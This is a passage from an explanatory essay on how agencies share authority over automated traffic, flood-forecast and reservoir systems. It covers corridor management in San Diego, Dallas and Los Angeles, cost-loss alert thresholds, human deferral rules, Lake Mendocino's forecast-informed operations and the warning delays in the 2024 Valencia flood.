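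Operators could also decline their own agency's part of a plan. The Federal Highway Administration gives the example of an operator who knows about a burst water main, and notes that refusals were rare. Landau had this kind of second check in mind, because the operator knows something the system's data may lack. But a partial refusal can be awkward if the freeway signs are already sending drivers to a street where the lights haven't changed.

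How much the system did without a person is less clear. In a test plan written before the launch, Lee and Pack expected operators to be able to review and modify automatically generated plans. Caltrans' *Integrated Traffic Management for the San Diego County I-15 Corridor* (2016) confirms that the finished system could act automatically or after approval, but that does not show how often it did each.

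### Dallas approved whole plans

The Dallas system covered US-75, a freeway with no room for more lanes, along with its frontage roads, parallel streets, buses and light rail. Dallas Area Rapid Transit (DART) led a group that included the state transport department, the tollway authority and five cities. The system began operating in April 2013.

Committees from these agencies divided the corridor into sections and worked out responses to the kinds of event that happened most often. They eventually approved more than 400 plans. Robinson and colleagues reproduce an example of the rules for choosing among them, which refers to Greenville Avenue, a street that runs parallel to the freeway:

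| Response | Lanes affected | Freeway speed | Queue | Frontage-road speed | Greenville Avenue speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short diversion to frontage road | 1 or more | Under 30 mph | 0.5 to 1 mile | Over 20 mph | Not used |
| Long diversion to frontage road | 1 or more | Under 30 mph | 1 mile or more | Over 20 mph | Not used |
| Diversion to frontage road and Greenville Avenue | 2 or more | Under 30 mph | 1 mile or more | Under 20 mph | Over 20 mph |
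| The same diversion, plus public transport | 2 or more | Under 30 mph | 4 miles or more | Under 20 mph | Under 20 mph |
| Return to normal | None | Over 30 mph | Under 0.5 mile | Not used | Not used |

The response that includes public transport also depends on whether the park-and-ride car parks and trains are more or less than 85% full.

If a crash blocks two lanes and leaves a two-mile queue, with traffic moving at 15 mph on the freeway, 12 mph on the frontage road and 28 mph on Greenville Avenue, the rules select a diversion to both the frontage road and Greenville Avenue. Anyone can check this choice by hand, but checking San Diego's choice would require rerunning a traffic simulation.

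The example also has gaps. If the same crash happened when traffic on Greenville Avenue had slowed to 15 mph, no row would apply, because the response for two slow roads requires a queue of at least four miles. The complete rules may have covered this case, but any fixed list will miss some cases, and somebody has to decide what to do in them.

In Dallas that person was probably the *ICM coordinator*, for whom DART funded one full-time post. After agency staff entered an incident, the expert rules selected a plan, and a traffic model predicted its effects over the next 30 minutes to check whether it would help. The coordinator then approved or rejected the plan. If the coordinator approved it, the system sent it to the agencies, which reported whether they were ready, carried out their parts and confirmed they had done so. Either the coordinator or the agency that owned the incident could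 close it.

The coordinator could therefore stop a joint plan, but the agencies still operated their own signals and trains. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agencies kept formal authority over their assets, while the coordinator had a good deal of real authority over which plan they saw. Robinson and colleagues add that the software could also lose influence if it kept proposing plans that broke agreements between the agencies, because the coordinator would be less likely to rely on it.

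Approving so many plans took a lot of work, but the agencies used them sparingly. Robinson and colleagues report that Dallas and San Diego each used an average of one to five response plans a week. Even five a week is only 260 a year, so many of the 400 plans probably went a year or more without use. By then a road layout may have changed, or the engineer who approved the plan may have left. The agencies held monthly debriefs and kept revising the plans, which must have helped, but reviews after incidents won't reveal a fault in a plan that nobody has used.

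### Los Angeles separated the roles

Interstate 210 (I-210) runs through Pasadena and several smaller cities east of Los Angeles. The project's designers had the experience of San Diego and Dallas to learn from. In their 2015 design, which Robinson and colleagues summarise, they divided the work as follows:

- The **corridor manager** oversees the whole corridor and makes sure that agencies do what they agreed to do, but has authority only within his or her own agency.
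- **Traffic managers** at each agency keep control of that agency's equipment.
- **Core system operators** accept or reject recommendations when automated control is not available.
- The **system manager** maintains and repairs the system, and preferably comes from the agency that houses the servers.
- A **technical committee**, with members from every agency that helps to operate the system, evaluates proposed changes and checks performance.
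- A **steering committee** deals with funding, legal questions and strategy.

This design separates running the system from deciding on its outputs. The system manager can repair a server without gaining authority over Pasadena's traffic lights. Requests to change the system go to a committee that includes the affected agencies, so a software update is less likely to alter a city's decision rights without its knowledge.

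The corridor manager has the hardest job, because he or she must make sure agencies keep their promises but can't give them orders. The arrangement may work well while everyone benefits. But a city that repeatedly receives diverted traffic and gets little in return could stop cooperating, and the manager would have to persuade it or take the matter to a committee.

If operators accept or reject recommendations only when automated control is unavailable, then at other times the agencies' real decision is the one they made when they approved the rules. The list of people on shift would then be misleading about who is deciding.

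A plan approved in advance by every agency in a corridor can still affect agencies outside it. Interstate 10 runs parallel to I-210, and a plan that relieves one may send drivers to the other. Caltrans' *Management of Multiple Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Corridors* (2022) describes a research project that used traffic data to find out when an incident on one corridor should influence decisions on another.

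### Did the corridors work?

Much of the evidence on benefits comes from simulation. Before full evaluations were available, Dion and Skabardonis reported in *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (2015) that simulations consistently showed benefits greater than costs. The later assessment of the system in operation also relied on traffic models, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Agencies that manage multimodal transportation corridors can use AMS methodology* (2018).

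Models are useful because nobody can observe how long a queue would have been without the plan. But their results depend on their assumptions. A model that assumes many drivers obey a diversion sign will show time savings from the system even if most drivers ignored the sign. Alexiadis (2016), in *Integrated Corridor Management Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation for the I-15 Corridor*, planned to reduce this problem by basing the assumptions on surveys of travellers and by modelling the system as the agencies had deployed it, which could differ from the original design.

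The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that this modelling showed shorter and more reliable travel times, with benefits that easily outweighed costs. It also reports that the agencies activated the system only a small number of times during the evaluation period. The system mainly helped with crashes, sporting events and bad weather. Few drivers said it had led them to switch to public transport.

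The small number of activations is a little surprising. Traffic on a congested freeway probably slows to 10 mph below free-flow speed on most working days, so the trigger alone can't easily explain it. Perhaps few plans scored better than doing nothing, or the agencies restricted the situations in which they would use the system. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because the first explanation would mean that rare activation was appropriate, and the second that the agencies had agreed to less than they needed.

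Dallas claimed a larger return, of 20 to 1, worth $278.8 million over ten years. The claim appears in a 2015 report on a system that started in 2013, so most of the benefit must have been projected.

In both San Diego and Dallas, the agencies approved some things in advance and kept control of their own equipment, and neither group let one lead agency decide everything. The results show that this mixture can work, but not that it works better than a strong lead agency would, because none of this evidence compares the three arrangements directly.

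The U.S. Department of Transportation counts better cooperation and understanding between agencies among the main benefits of the San Diego project, although the traffic models didn't measure this. It also warns that the partners needed time to trust one another and the software. They spent April to December 2011 agreeing on how they would operate the system, which entered full operation in February 2014. The Federal Highway Administration concluded in 2019 that agencies can benefit without heavy automation, and that heavily automated systems need more research and testing. Agencies that can't yet agree to let a system act automatically may still gain a lot from writing plans together.

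The river regulator could use both methods. It could pre-authorise releases for ordinary storms, as the Dallas agencies did with their plans. It could also set a limit modelled on San Diego's school-zone rule, banning large releases while fish are spawning, however well those releases scored.

### Rules that nobody has published

An agency that wants to copy these corridors will have trouble finding the rules. Robinson and colleagues searched widely, asked people in the field and consulted an expert panel, but found no detailed specification of business rules for this kind of system. Their guide offers general principles instead. In places they infer that agreements between agencies must have shaped the software, because the agencies could hardly have coordinated otherwise. Two years later, the Federal Highway Administration still listed a baseline set of business rules as something regions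 wanted.

The Dallas thresholds and San Diego's school-zone limit therefore show only a small part of the full rules. If those rules exist only in software, the people who maintain it may be the only ones who know exactly what the agencies agreed to. A new traffic engineer in Poway would struggle to find out why the system keeps choosing a particular street, let alone argue for a change. Robinson and colleagues ask how partners can know what went into the rules and what changed in each update, but leave the question open.

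These projects are also getting old. They relied mainly on written rules and traffic simulation, and in 2019 the Federal Highway Administration still treated machine learning as something for regions to develop further. The U.S. Department of Transportation updated its San Diego case study in November 2025, but its results come from the demonstration, and it doesn't state whether the agencies still use the system. In February 2022, Caltrans wrote that the I-210 pilot "aims to deploy" a system. Caltrans' undated guide, *Project Planning*, calls that system "proposed", although the wording may come from older project documents.

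The idea has since spread to Iowa, which began deploying corridor-management technologies around Des Moines in 2021, and Tennessee, which has been building a similar system on Interstate 24. Before copying San Diego's rules or Dallas's plans, an agency should ask the operators there which ones they still use.

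## At what risk should the system alert each agency?

The Dallas rules used conditions that detectors can measure, such as traffic speed and queue length. A flood forecast is harder to turn into a rule because it gives only a probability. When the model in the river example puts the chance of a flood at 30% on a Friday evening, each agency has to know whether 30% is high enough for it to act.

### The cost-loss rule

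Economists and meteorologists usually approach this with the *cost-loss rule*. Suppose that acting costs *C* whether or not the flood comes, and that it avoids a loss of *L* if the flood does come. An agency that acts pays *C*. If it waits, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so waiting costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / *L*

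For example, if closing a riverside car park costs $1,000 and would save $20,000 worth of cars from a flood, closing it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

*L* includes only the loss that acting avoids. If an early release from a dam would reduce flood damage from $10 million to $6 million, *L* is $4 million.

The rule works only if the probability is calibrated and the agencies agree on what it refers to. A 5% chance of a flood on each of the next five days is about a 23% chance of at least one flood over the whole period, if the days are independent. The probability could therefore cross an agency's threshold just because somebody changed the forecast period, so the agencies should agree on the place, the water level and the period before they choose a percentage.

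A more basic objection is that the rule minimises average cost over many decisions. That suits a city that deals with minor flooding every winter, but it's less suitable when one flood could kill people or when the law requires a warning regardless of cost. An agency can allow for this by raising *L*, but it should record that it has done so, because a 5% threshold looks like a technical setting even when it depends on someone's judgement of what a life is worth.

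### Three thresholds for one forecast

The three deciding agencies in the river example face different costs. Suppose a warning costs the city $50,000 in closed shops and overtime, and saves $1 million if the flood comes, because people have moved their cars and belongings. An early release costs the dam authority $1 million in lost water. The regulator must also count $600,000 of harm to the river.

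| Decision | Cost of acting | Loss avoided in a flood | Threshold | Decision at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City warns residents | $50,000 | $1 million | 0.05 | Warn |
| Dam authority releases water | $1 million | $4 million | 0.25 | Release |
| Regulator consents to the release | $1.6 million | $4 million | 0.40 | Refuse |

At 30%, the release would avoid $1.2 million of damage on average. That is more than the dam authority's cost but less than the regulator's, so the dam authority wants to release and the regulator would refuse. Both accept the forecast, and neither has made a mistake. They would agree at a forecast below 25% or above 40%, but between those values they need a separate rule on whose decision prevails.

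The dam authority's threshold also depends on when it bears the cost. A storm big enough to flood the town would probably refill the reservoir, so the authority may lose the water only if the storm misses. The average cost of releasing is then (1 − *p*) × *C*, which lowers the threshold from 25% to *C* / (*C* + *L*), or 20%. Friday evening's decision is the same under either threshold, but a 22% forecast would justify releasing only under the lower one.

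A single threshold would be simpler, but it would serve at least one agency badly. If all three agencies used 25%, the city would not issue a warning at a forecast of 15%, accepting an average loss of $150,000 to save the $50,000 cost of a warning. If they all used 5%, the dam authority would release water at a forecast of 10%, spending $1 million to avoid an average of $400,000 in damage. The forecasting office can avoid both errors by sending everyone the same probability and letting each agency apply its own threshold.

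These are thresholds for acting, and the system should usually alert an agency before the forecast reaches them. An alert takes a duty officer a few minutes, a far smaller burden than a release. If the dam authority needs three hours to bring in staff, it might ask for an alert at 15%. The dam authority will ask the regulator for consent at 25%, so the regulator needs an alert by then, even though it wouldn't consent until 40%. If the system alerted the regulator only at 40%, the regulator's duty officer would first learn of the disagreement when the dam authority called.

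### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Some systems send a simple alert instead of a probability. Suppose such a system checks the river every hour, and a dangerous rise begins in one hour out of 1,000. It detects 95% of these rises and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other hours.

Over 100,000 hours there will be 100 dangerous rises, and the system will detect 95 of them. It will also raise false alarms in 2% of the other 99,900 hours, or 1,998 times. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, about 4.5%, will be real. This is just below the city's threshold of 5%, so even the city, which has the least to lose from a false alarm, shouldn't warn residents on the basis of an alert alone.

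If the system detected every dangerous rise, the share of its alerts that are real would barely increase, to 4.8%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise the share to 8.7%. If an official also checked a camera image and was as accurate as the system, about 69% of the rises they both reported would be real, provided that they made their mistakes independently.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that this system detects 95% of dangerous rises. Agencies should therefore also ask what share of its alerts were correct at a site where dangerous rises are about as rare as on their own river.

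### How many alerts can a person handle?

Industrial control rooms have struggled with too many alarms for decades, and two documents from that field give limits. EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, also rates about one every ten minutes as acceptable, and gives about two in ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. It defines more than ten in ten minutes as an alarm flood.

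Those limits are for people whose job is to watch a plant, so they're too high for a duty officer who is asleep at home or has other work. They also don't account for how many alarms are false. With 100 gauges like the one above, an office would receive about 50 alerts a day. That is well under the limit of one every ten minutes, but only about two of the 50 would be real, and staff would probably learn to ignore the alerts.

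An average alert rate can also hide the worst hour. When a storm arrives, dozens of gauges on the same river may cross their thresholds within minutes, just when the duty officer is busiest. Combining these alerts into one per flood, with a list of the gauges, would reduce the officer's load without leaving out any gauge.

If there are still too many alerts, an agency can add staff or raise the threshold. Raising the threshold means missing more events, so the agency that would bear the loss should decide whether to raise it. The forecasting office shouldn't raise it for the agency just because the office's own telephone line is overloaded.

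### When should the model ask a person?

A model's classification may also be uncertain. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a system that sorts things into categories should leave a case undecided. Suppose that a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to ask a person, and that the person is always right, as the simplest version of the rule assumes. The system should then decide alone only if its chance of error is below 10%. In this example, a smoke detector should refer an image to a person unless the probability that it shows smoke is above 90% or below 10%.

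The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. If a needless dispatch costs 10, a missed fire costs 1,000 and a check still costs 1, the detector should dismiss an image only when the chance of fire is below 0.1%. It could recommend sending an engine without a check when the chance is above 90%. A person should check every image in between, and there may be many of them.

Chow's rule depends only on how unsure the model is. *Predict Responsibly* (2018), by the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, also takes into account how accurate the person is. Its approach, *learning to defer*, trains a model to pass on the cases in which the person is likely to do better. If the detector is right about 70% of foggy night images and dispatchers are right about only 60%, passing those images on leads to more errors, however unsure the detector is. But a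 dispatcher who knows the Geysers may recognise steam far more reliably than the detector does.

To learn when a system should defer to a person, developers need records of what people decided in similar cases and whether they were right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) shows how to use such records to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Agencies sharing a system would have to ask whose decisions are in the records, because a model that learned when to defer to experienced dispatchers in one county may defer at the wrong times to new staff in another.

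Neither method gives a reason to refer every forecast near 50% to a hydrologist. A calibrated 30% may mean that nobody can yet know where the storm will go. A hydrologist could help if the forecast were uncertain because a gauge had failed or because the river was behaving in a way that never occurred in the model's data. A shared system should therefore report these problems separately from the flood probability, so that a duty officer can tell whether the forecast is unreliable or the weather is just hard to predict.

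### Lake Mendocino before forecasts

The agencies at Lake Mendocino had to choose an acceptable level of risk for a real dam. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, controls the flood space above Sonoma Water's supply. The boundary between them, the *guide curve*, allowed 68,400 acre-feet of supply in winter and 111,000 in summer. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

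*Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) reports that under the old manual, the Corps released any water above the guide curve as quickly as it could, whatever the forecast. In effect, the Corps had to act on every winter day as if a flood might be coming. *Sonoma County declares dry water supply for Russian River area* (CBS News) dates the case for change to 2013. After heavy rain in November and December, the Corps began releasing water to make room for more rain, but no more came that season. The releases continued until May, when the lake was half full.

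Corps policy gave operators limited freedom to do otherwise. Under a sentence added to a Corps regulation in 2016, operators could use forecasts for planning, but they were to base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable (Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*). The agencies therefore tried out forecasts through temporary exceptions to the manual, which the Corps calls deviations, while they worked on a permanent change. The approach is known as *forecast-informed reservoir operations*.

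### How much risk to accept

Sonoma Water developed a method that uses an *ensemble forecast*, which is a set of equally likely scenarios for the weather and the river. The version that researchers tested had 61 scenarios, each lasting 15 days. Jasperse and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The program adds the inflow in each scenario to the water already in the lake, assuming that nobody releases any.
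2. For each of the next 15 days, it counts the share of scenarios in which storage exceeds 111,000 acre-feet.
3. It compares that share with a *risk tolerance curve*, which gives the largest acceptable share for each day.
4. If the share is too high, it looks for a release that would bring it back to the curve without breaking the limits on river flow.

Suppose the curve allows 20% on day ten and 15 of the 61 scenarios, or about 25%, exceed the limit. The program then recommends a release large enough to leave no more than 12 above the limit. For day three the curve might allow only 5%, or three scenarios. Accepting more risk for later days makes sense because the operators can still release water if the forecast gets worse. The curve is therefore a series of thresholds that get stricter as less time remains to act.

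None of this involves a learned model in the way that the smoke detector does. The forecasts come from weather and river models with statistical corrections, and the release program follows written steps. But the curve itself came from data. The supporting information to Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, explains how they chose it. They simulated the lake from 1985 to 2010 with more than a thousand candidate curves and gave each a score:

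score = (*S* + *Q*) × *NoSpill*

*S* measures how much water the lake held on May 10, at the start of the dry season. *Q* measures how well the curve limited flooding downstream at Hopland. Both run from 0 to 1. *NoSpill* is 1 if water never went over the emergency spillway and 0 if it did, so a single spill reduced the score to zero.

The cost-loss rule would instead have put a price on a spill and weighed it against the water saved. Delaney and colleagues included the term because reservoir operators said they strongly disliked spills, although the dam's designers had expected one about every 50 years. The curve therefore reflects how operators feel about a spill as well as the damage it would do. I think that's defensible, since the operators have to use the method, but another agency should copy the curve only if it shares their dislike of spills.

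The researchers also tested how much the choice of curve depended on the years they used. In five trials, they chose the best curve from 16 years and tested it on the other ten. Three trials produced the same curve. In the fifth, the 16 years did not include the flood of February 1986, and the chosen curve caused a spill when they tested it on the ten years that did. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the curve they adopted for the study is probably *overfitted*, meaning that it suits those particular years too closely.

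The forecasts also tended to be too low for the first six days, when the actual inflow landed near or above the top of the 61 scenarios too often. If 10% of scenarios exceed the limit, the real risk may be higher than 10%. A curve chosen with the same forecasts may partly correct for this, because a curve that relied too heavily on them would have caused spills in the simulation. But that protection could disappear if the forecasters improved their model and nobody adjusted the curve.

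### Two very different winters

The Corps used a version of this method in the winters of 2019 and 2020. It could keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of water in the flood space, and it remained responsible for every release of that water. The agencies' documents don't support the CBS report's implication that some of the Corps' responsibility passed to Sonoma Water. In 2020 the Corps could also lower the lake into the supply space before a storm, but only if Sonoma Water approved, so each agency still controlled its own storage space.

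The river model in the first section had a circular problem, because the forecast for the town depended on a release nobody had yet chosen. Jasperse and colleagues describe a practical solution, an online tool in which operators could compare the release required by the old manual, the one recommended by the ensemble method and one they entered themselves. Only the Corps could select a plan and send it to the National Weather Service's river forecasters, who used it in their downstream forecasts.

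The winter of 2019 was wet, and by the end the extra storage made no difference. In February the forecasts failed to show that an *atmospheric river*, a long band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain, would stall over the basin, so the operators had less warning than usual. They still managed the lake safely. Afterwards, the Corps' San Francisco district was reluctant to let the lake start refilling earlier in spring, even though tests had shown this would save the most water.

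The next winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the lake ended it with 19% more water (over 11,000 acre-feet) than it would have had under the old rules. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* adds that the water captured in February 2020 probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

### What the Corps adopted

Officials signed the revised manual on October 22, 2025, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The Corps no longer needs a temporary exception to keep the extra water.

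The manual doesn't seem to make the risk tolerance curve its formal rule. Jasperse and colleagues had recommended a version of the ensemble method, but according to Russian River Flood Control's notice, the draft manual bases the extra storage on a *deterministic* forecast, which gives a single prediction of streamflow for the next five days. A Western States Water Council letter (2025) about the finished manual also refers to five-day forecasts. Sonoma Water still runs the ensemble at least once a day in winter and spring, and uses it to recommend releases for the Corps to consider.

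Five days may be enough because the Corps can empty the extra space fairly quickly. At that level the maximum release is 4,000 cubic feet per second, or about 7,900 acre-feet a day. Releasing 11,650 acre-feet would take about a day and a half if no water were flowing in and the river downstream had room for it. It would take longer during a storm, so the operators need to start early.

Jasperse and colleagues tested a five-day rule in simulation. It allowed extra storage until the forecast inflow exceeded 15,000 acre-feet, and above 20,000 it lowered the lake below the normal guide curve. The extra storage became available again only when the forecast fell to 3,000 acre-feet below the trigger. Without this gap, a forecast that moved between 14,900 and 15,100 would have changed the plan every day. The dam authority in the river example could likewise start a release at 25% and stop it only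 when the forecast fell below 20%, to spare the fish from repeated opening and closing of the gates.

The five-day rule raised the typical amount of water in the lake on May 10 by 18%, nearly as much as the 20% under the recommended ensemble method. Expected flood damage along the river hardly changed under either, at about $15 million a year.

The first year under the new manual went well. A Sonoma Water engineer said in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) that Lake Mendocino held 84,000 acre-feet in April 2026 and would have held less than 68,000 without the forecasts. In *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E), a research centre at Scripps that helped to develop the method, puts the total gain at the lake from 2017 to March 2026 at about 54,500 acre-feet. Both gains are relative to what the old rules would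 have required, so they depend partly on assumptions about how operators would have followed those rules.

There is much less evidence about extreme floods. Sonoma Water reports no increase in downstream flooding during seven years of trials, but that is too short a period to test a dam against a 200-year flood. Jasperse and colleagues therefore simulated larger versions of past storms. In a 200-year flood, the recommended ensemble method reduced the flow over the emergency spillway by 79% compared with the old rules, and the five-day rule reduced it by 59%. The type of forecast probably doesn't explain the difference, because another ensemble method, which let operators store much more water, reduced the flow by only 60%. The difference may have depended more on how much water each rule allowed operators to keep and how far they could lower the lake before the storm.

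## Why do warnings stall between agencies?

Even a well-chosen threshold helps only if the reading that crosses it reaches somebody who understands it and can act. On October 29, 2024, torrential rain in the Spanish province of Valencia flooded the Poyo, an often dry ravine that runs through towns near the city of Valencia. Automatic gauges measured the rain and the rising water, but the regional government didn't send an alert to people's phones until 20:11, more than an hour and a half after the ravine had overflowed. The storm, known in Spain as a *dana*, killed 233 people in the province, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026).

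### One network of gauges, several agencies

The Júcar river authority (CHJ), a national body, runs the *Sistema Automático de Información Hidrológica* (SAIH), a network of gauges for rain, rivers and reservoirs. The CHJ uses it to manage rivers and dams, and emergency services use it to judge flood danger. The system uses fixed thresholds, not a learned model.

The SAIH also relies partly on people. Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno*, a written reply to a member of parliament, says that the network e-mails rain figures automatically when they cross certain thresholds, but that technicians must validate flow figures before sending them. Anyone can see the live figures on the river authority's website.

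According to a minute-by-minute log of the day published by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), a rain notice went out when a gauge recorded more than 30 mm in an hour or 50 mm in four hours. A flow notice gave the watercourse, the flow in cubic metres per second (m³/s) and whether it was rising or falling, often with the time of the measurement.

AEMET, the state weather agency, warns about rain. The regional government, the Generalitat, is responsible for civil protection. Its emergency coordination centre can issue a *hydrological alert*, an instruction to towns at imminent risk of flooding to protect their residents. Phone alerts to the public go through a separate system, ES-Alert. The river authority was therefore the system operator, and the Generalitat was the deciding agency for warnings.

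### The warning at midday

AEMET issued its first red warning of the day, for the southern coast, at 7:36. A forecaster had entered the wrong area in the system, so the agency phoned the Generalitat to correct it. By 9:43 AEMET had extended the red warning to the northern coast and the interior, where the Poyo rises.

At 11:40 a gauge recorded the Poyo carrying 264 m³/s and rising. The river authority e-mailed this to the emergency centre at 12:07, and the centre issued a hydrological alert at 12:20, 40 minutes after the measurement.

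Police in Riba-roja, a town on the ravine, were watching the same water. In radio recordings that begin at 12:02, an officer says the ravine is full from bank to bank although it hasn't rained there for over an hour, and concludes that the water must be coming from Chiva, upstream. À Punt's *La jutgessa de la dana incorpora a la causa missatges* (2026) reports that the investigating judge has added these recordings to the case. Such ravines are dangerous because a flood can arrive where it isn't raining, so people downstream may have no sign of it unless someone tells them.

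The flow then fell to 120 m³/s at 13:20, 56 at 14:35 and 29 at 15:50. The river authority reported each figure, the last at 16:13. MITECO's *Datos disponibles proporcionados por la Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar durante la DANA* (2024) points out that the falling figures didn't cancel the midday alert. That is correct, but few people will expect a larger flood when a four-hour-old alert has been followed by three reassuring notices.

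### The afternoon by the clock

The times below come mainly from the ministry's documents. The ministry is a party to the dispute over responsibility, but the Generalitat has relied on the same gap between e-mails in its own defence. The time an operator noticed the surge comes from her testimony, and the time of the overflow comes from a press report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16:13 | The river authority reports the Poyo at 29 m³/s and falling |
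| 16:26 | The SAIH sends a rain notice for Chiva, the first of seven for Chiva and the Poyo before the 18:43 e-mail |
| 16:55 | The river authority expects over 1,000 m³/s on another river, the Magro, within an hour |
| 17:00 | The Generalitat's emergency committee, the CECOPI, is due to meet |
| 17:30 | The Poyo is back at the flow that led to the midday alert |
| 18:05 | The river authority declares that the Forata dam, on the Magro, might fail |
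| About 18:18 | A SAIH operator notices the surge in the Poyo |
| About 18:30 | The Poyo overflows |
| 18:43 | The river authority reports the Poyo at 1,686 m³/s and rising |
| 18:55 | The flow reaches 2,282 m³/s and sweeps the gauge away |
| 20:11 | The Generalitat sends the phone alert |

The phone alert came 161 minutes after the Poyo returned to its midday level. The operator noticed the surge after about 48 minutes and sent the e-mail 25 minutes later. The alert followed 88 minutes after the e-mail, so a faster e-mail would have removed less than half of the delay.

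That morning, it had taken 40 minutes to get from measurement to hydrological alert. At the same pace, towns would have received the alert at 18:10, about 20 minutes before the ravine overflowed. That would still have been late for a town that needed to clear its streets.

At least four faults in the way agencies handed over warnings contributed to the delay:

- **Data without its meaning.** The sender passes on a figure but not what it implies for people downstream.
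- **No named recipient.** The message goes to a list of agencies, and no particular person has to deal with it.
- **No duty to acknowledge.** The sender doesn't know whether anyone has read the message, and no rule makes the recipient reply.
- **Unclear authority to warn.** People know about the danger but not whose approval the warning needs.

Agencies have to fix these separately, since a perfectly clear message still does nothing in an unread inbox.

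### What does 1,686 cubic metres per second mean?

An emergency officer who reads that a ravine is carrying 1,686 m³/s needs to know how much it can carry, which towns lie downstream and when the water will reach them. The flow notice contained none of this. The regional government argues that the CHJ's e-mails "did not warn of a real risk of overflow" (Bartual Bardisa, 2024).

But the figure was more than six times the flow that had led the same centre to issue an alert at midday. An officer with the earlier figure at hand could have seen that without knowing any hydrology. The notice would have been harder to overlook if the river authority had included the comparison.

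The 16:55 e-mail about the Magro was much more useful. It forecast the flow for the next hour, attributed it to water spilling from the dam, and named five places that might be affected: Montroi, Real, Alfarp, l'Alcudia and Algemesí. According to an emergency centre report described in Europa Press' *Técnicos de Emergencias no aludieron en un informe al desbordamiento del Poyo*, staff telephoned towns downstream, updated the hydrological alert and called the mayors to a meeting.

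The message's content isn't the only possible reason for the better response. A dam that might fail is alarming in itself, and Forata already had everyone's attention. Miguel Polo, the river authority's president, testified that he realised how serious the day was shortly before 17:00, when the dam's manager reported the water entering Forata, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of the Spanish parliament. The danger at Forata was real, as the government's reply puts the inflow at a once-in-10,000-years level. But that danger probably drew attention away from a ravine that had no dam, and so no dam manager to phone in a report.

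Officials can also misunderstand the weather warnings they receive. The red warning was for 180 mm of rain in twelve hours. José Ángel Núñez, AEMET's head of climatology in the region, told the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) that this figure is a minimum, and that Carlos Mazón, the region's president at the time of the flood, had described it as a maximum. Someone who makes that mistake will prepare for no more than 180 mm, but the river authority had recorded 445 mm at Chiva by 22:21.

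Núñez recommends meeting before the rain starts. He testified that the Generalitat had called such meetings ahead of earlier storms, including one in 2003. The forecaster speaks first and describes the possible scenarios, their uncertainty and their probable effects, because two red warnings can mean very different things. Nobody called such a meeting before October 29. He added that water can run from the head of the Horteta, a tributary of the Poyo, to the coastal lagoon in an hour and a half to two hours. Once a gauge shows the flood, there is little time left to explain what it means.

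### An e-mail to everyone

The SAIH operator who sent the 18:43 e-mail testified before the judge in June 2026. Levante-EMV's *Una técnica de la CHJ declara ante la jueza de la dana* (2026) reports her account from sources who were present. She and a hydrologist were responsible for validating the data, since gauges often produce errors. They were also watching 25 rain gauges, so they weren't looking at the Poyo constantly. A message arrives in their room when a reading crosses a threshold, but she noticed the surge while checking the gauges in turn. The article doesn't explain why an automatic message hadn't alerted her sooner.

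She then spent about 25 minutes on validation and notification, which she called the usual time. By then the flow was about ten times the highest level at which the river authority must notify others. She e-mailed all the agencies and was confident that everyone, including the town councils, already knew, because anyone could see the data online. Nobody contacted her about what the figure meant.

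She reasoned that agencies with the same data need to call only if they want something explained. That is understandable, but it can also lead to nobody acting on a message sent to many recipients. The river authority assumed that the emergency centre was watching the figures, while the Generalitat maintains that the river authority should have drawn attention to the danger.

Polo and other river authority officials were connected to the emergency committee's meeting, but the committee suspended it between about 18:00 and 19:00. The e-mail arrived during that break, when the people who could best explain it weren't in session with those who had to decide. With a rule naming one duty officer to telephone, whether or not the committee was sitting, the warning would not have depended on the meeting.

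The emergency centre also had information from the public. *Emergències va tramitar una allau d'avisos de la capçalera del barranc* (Marco, 2026) describes about thirty alerts about flooding in Chiva in barely an hour, in the centre's communications with local police. *La jueza de la dana incorpora una llamada al 112* (Marco, 2026) reports that a woman trapped in her car there with two children called the emergency line as the committee's meeting was beginning. The government's reply lists emergency calls and reports from town councils among the centre's sources for deciding on alerts, so staff didn't have to rely on the river authority alone.

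Yet an internal report the centre issued at 21:30, three hours after the overflow, didn't mention it. According to Europa Press, the report even stated that there was so far no information about hydrological problems. Thirty calls about flooded streets can look like thirty local incidents unless someone is responsible for mapping them alongside the river data.

### Nobody had to reply

The operator testified that the river authority can't confirm whether recipients have read its e-mails. She also said that, under an internal rule in place since 2015, staff send e-mails and don't telephone. This seems to conflict with the written protocol of that year, which OKDIARIO's *La operadora de la CHJ que envió al CECOPI el correo* quotes as calling telephone confirmation of receipt "advisable" in any case. The operator said that the manager of the SAIH had told her in person to stop calling, and that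 she didn't know whether any document recorded the change. OKDIARIO is a partisan outlet, but it quotes the protocol directly, and in both accounts she made no call.

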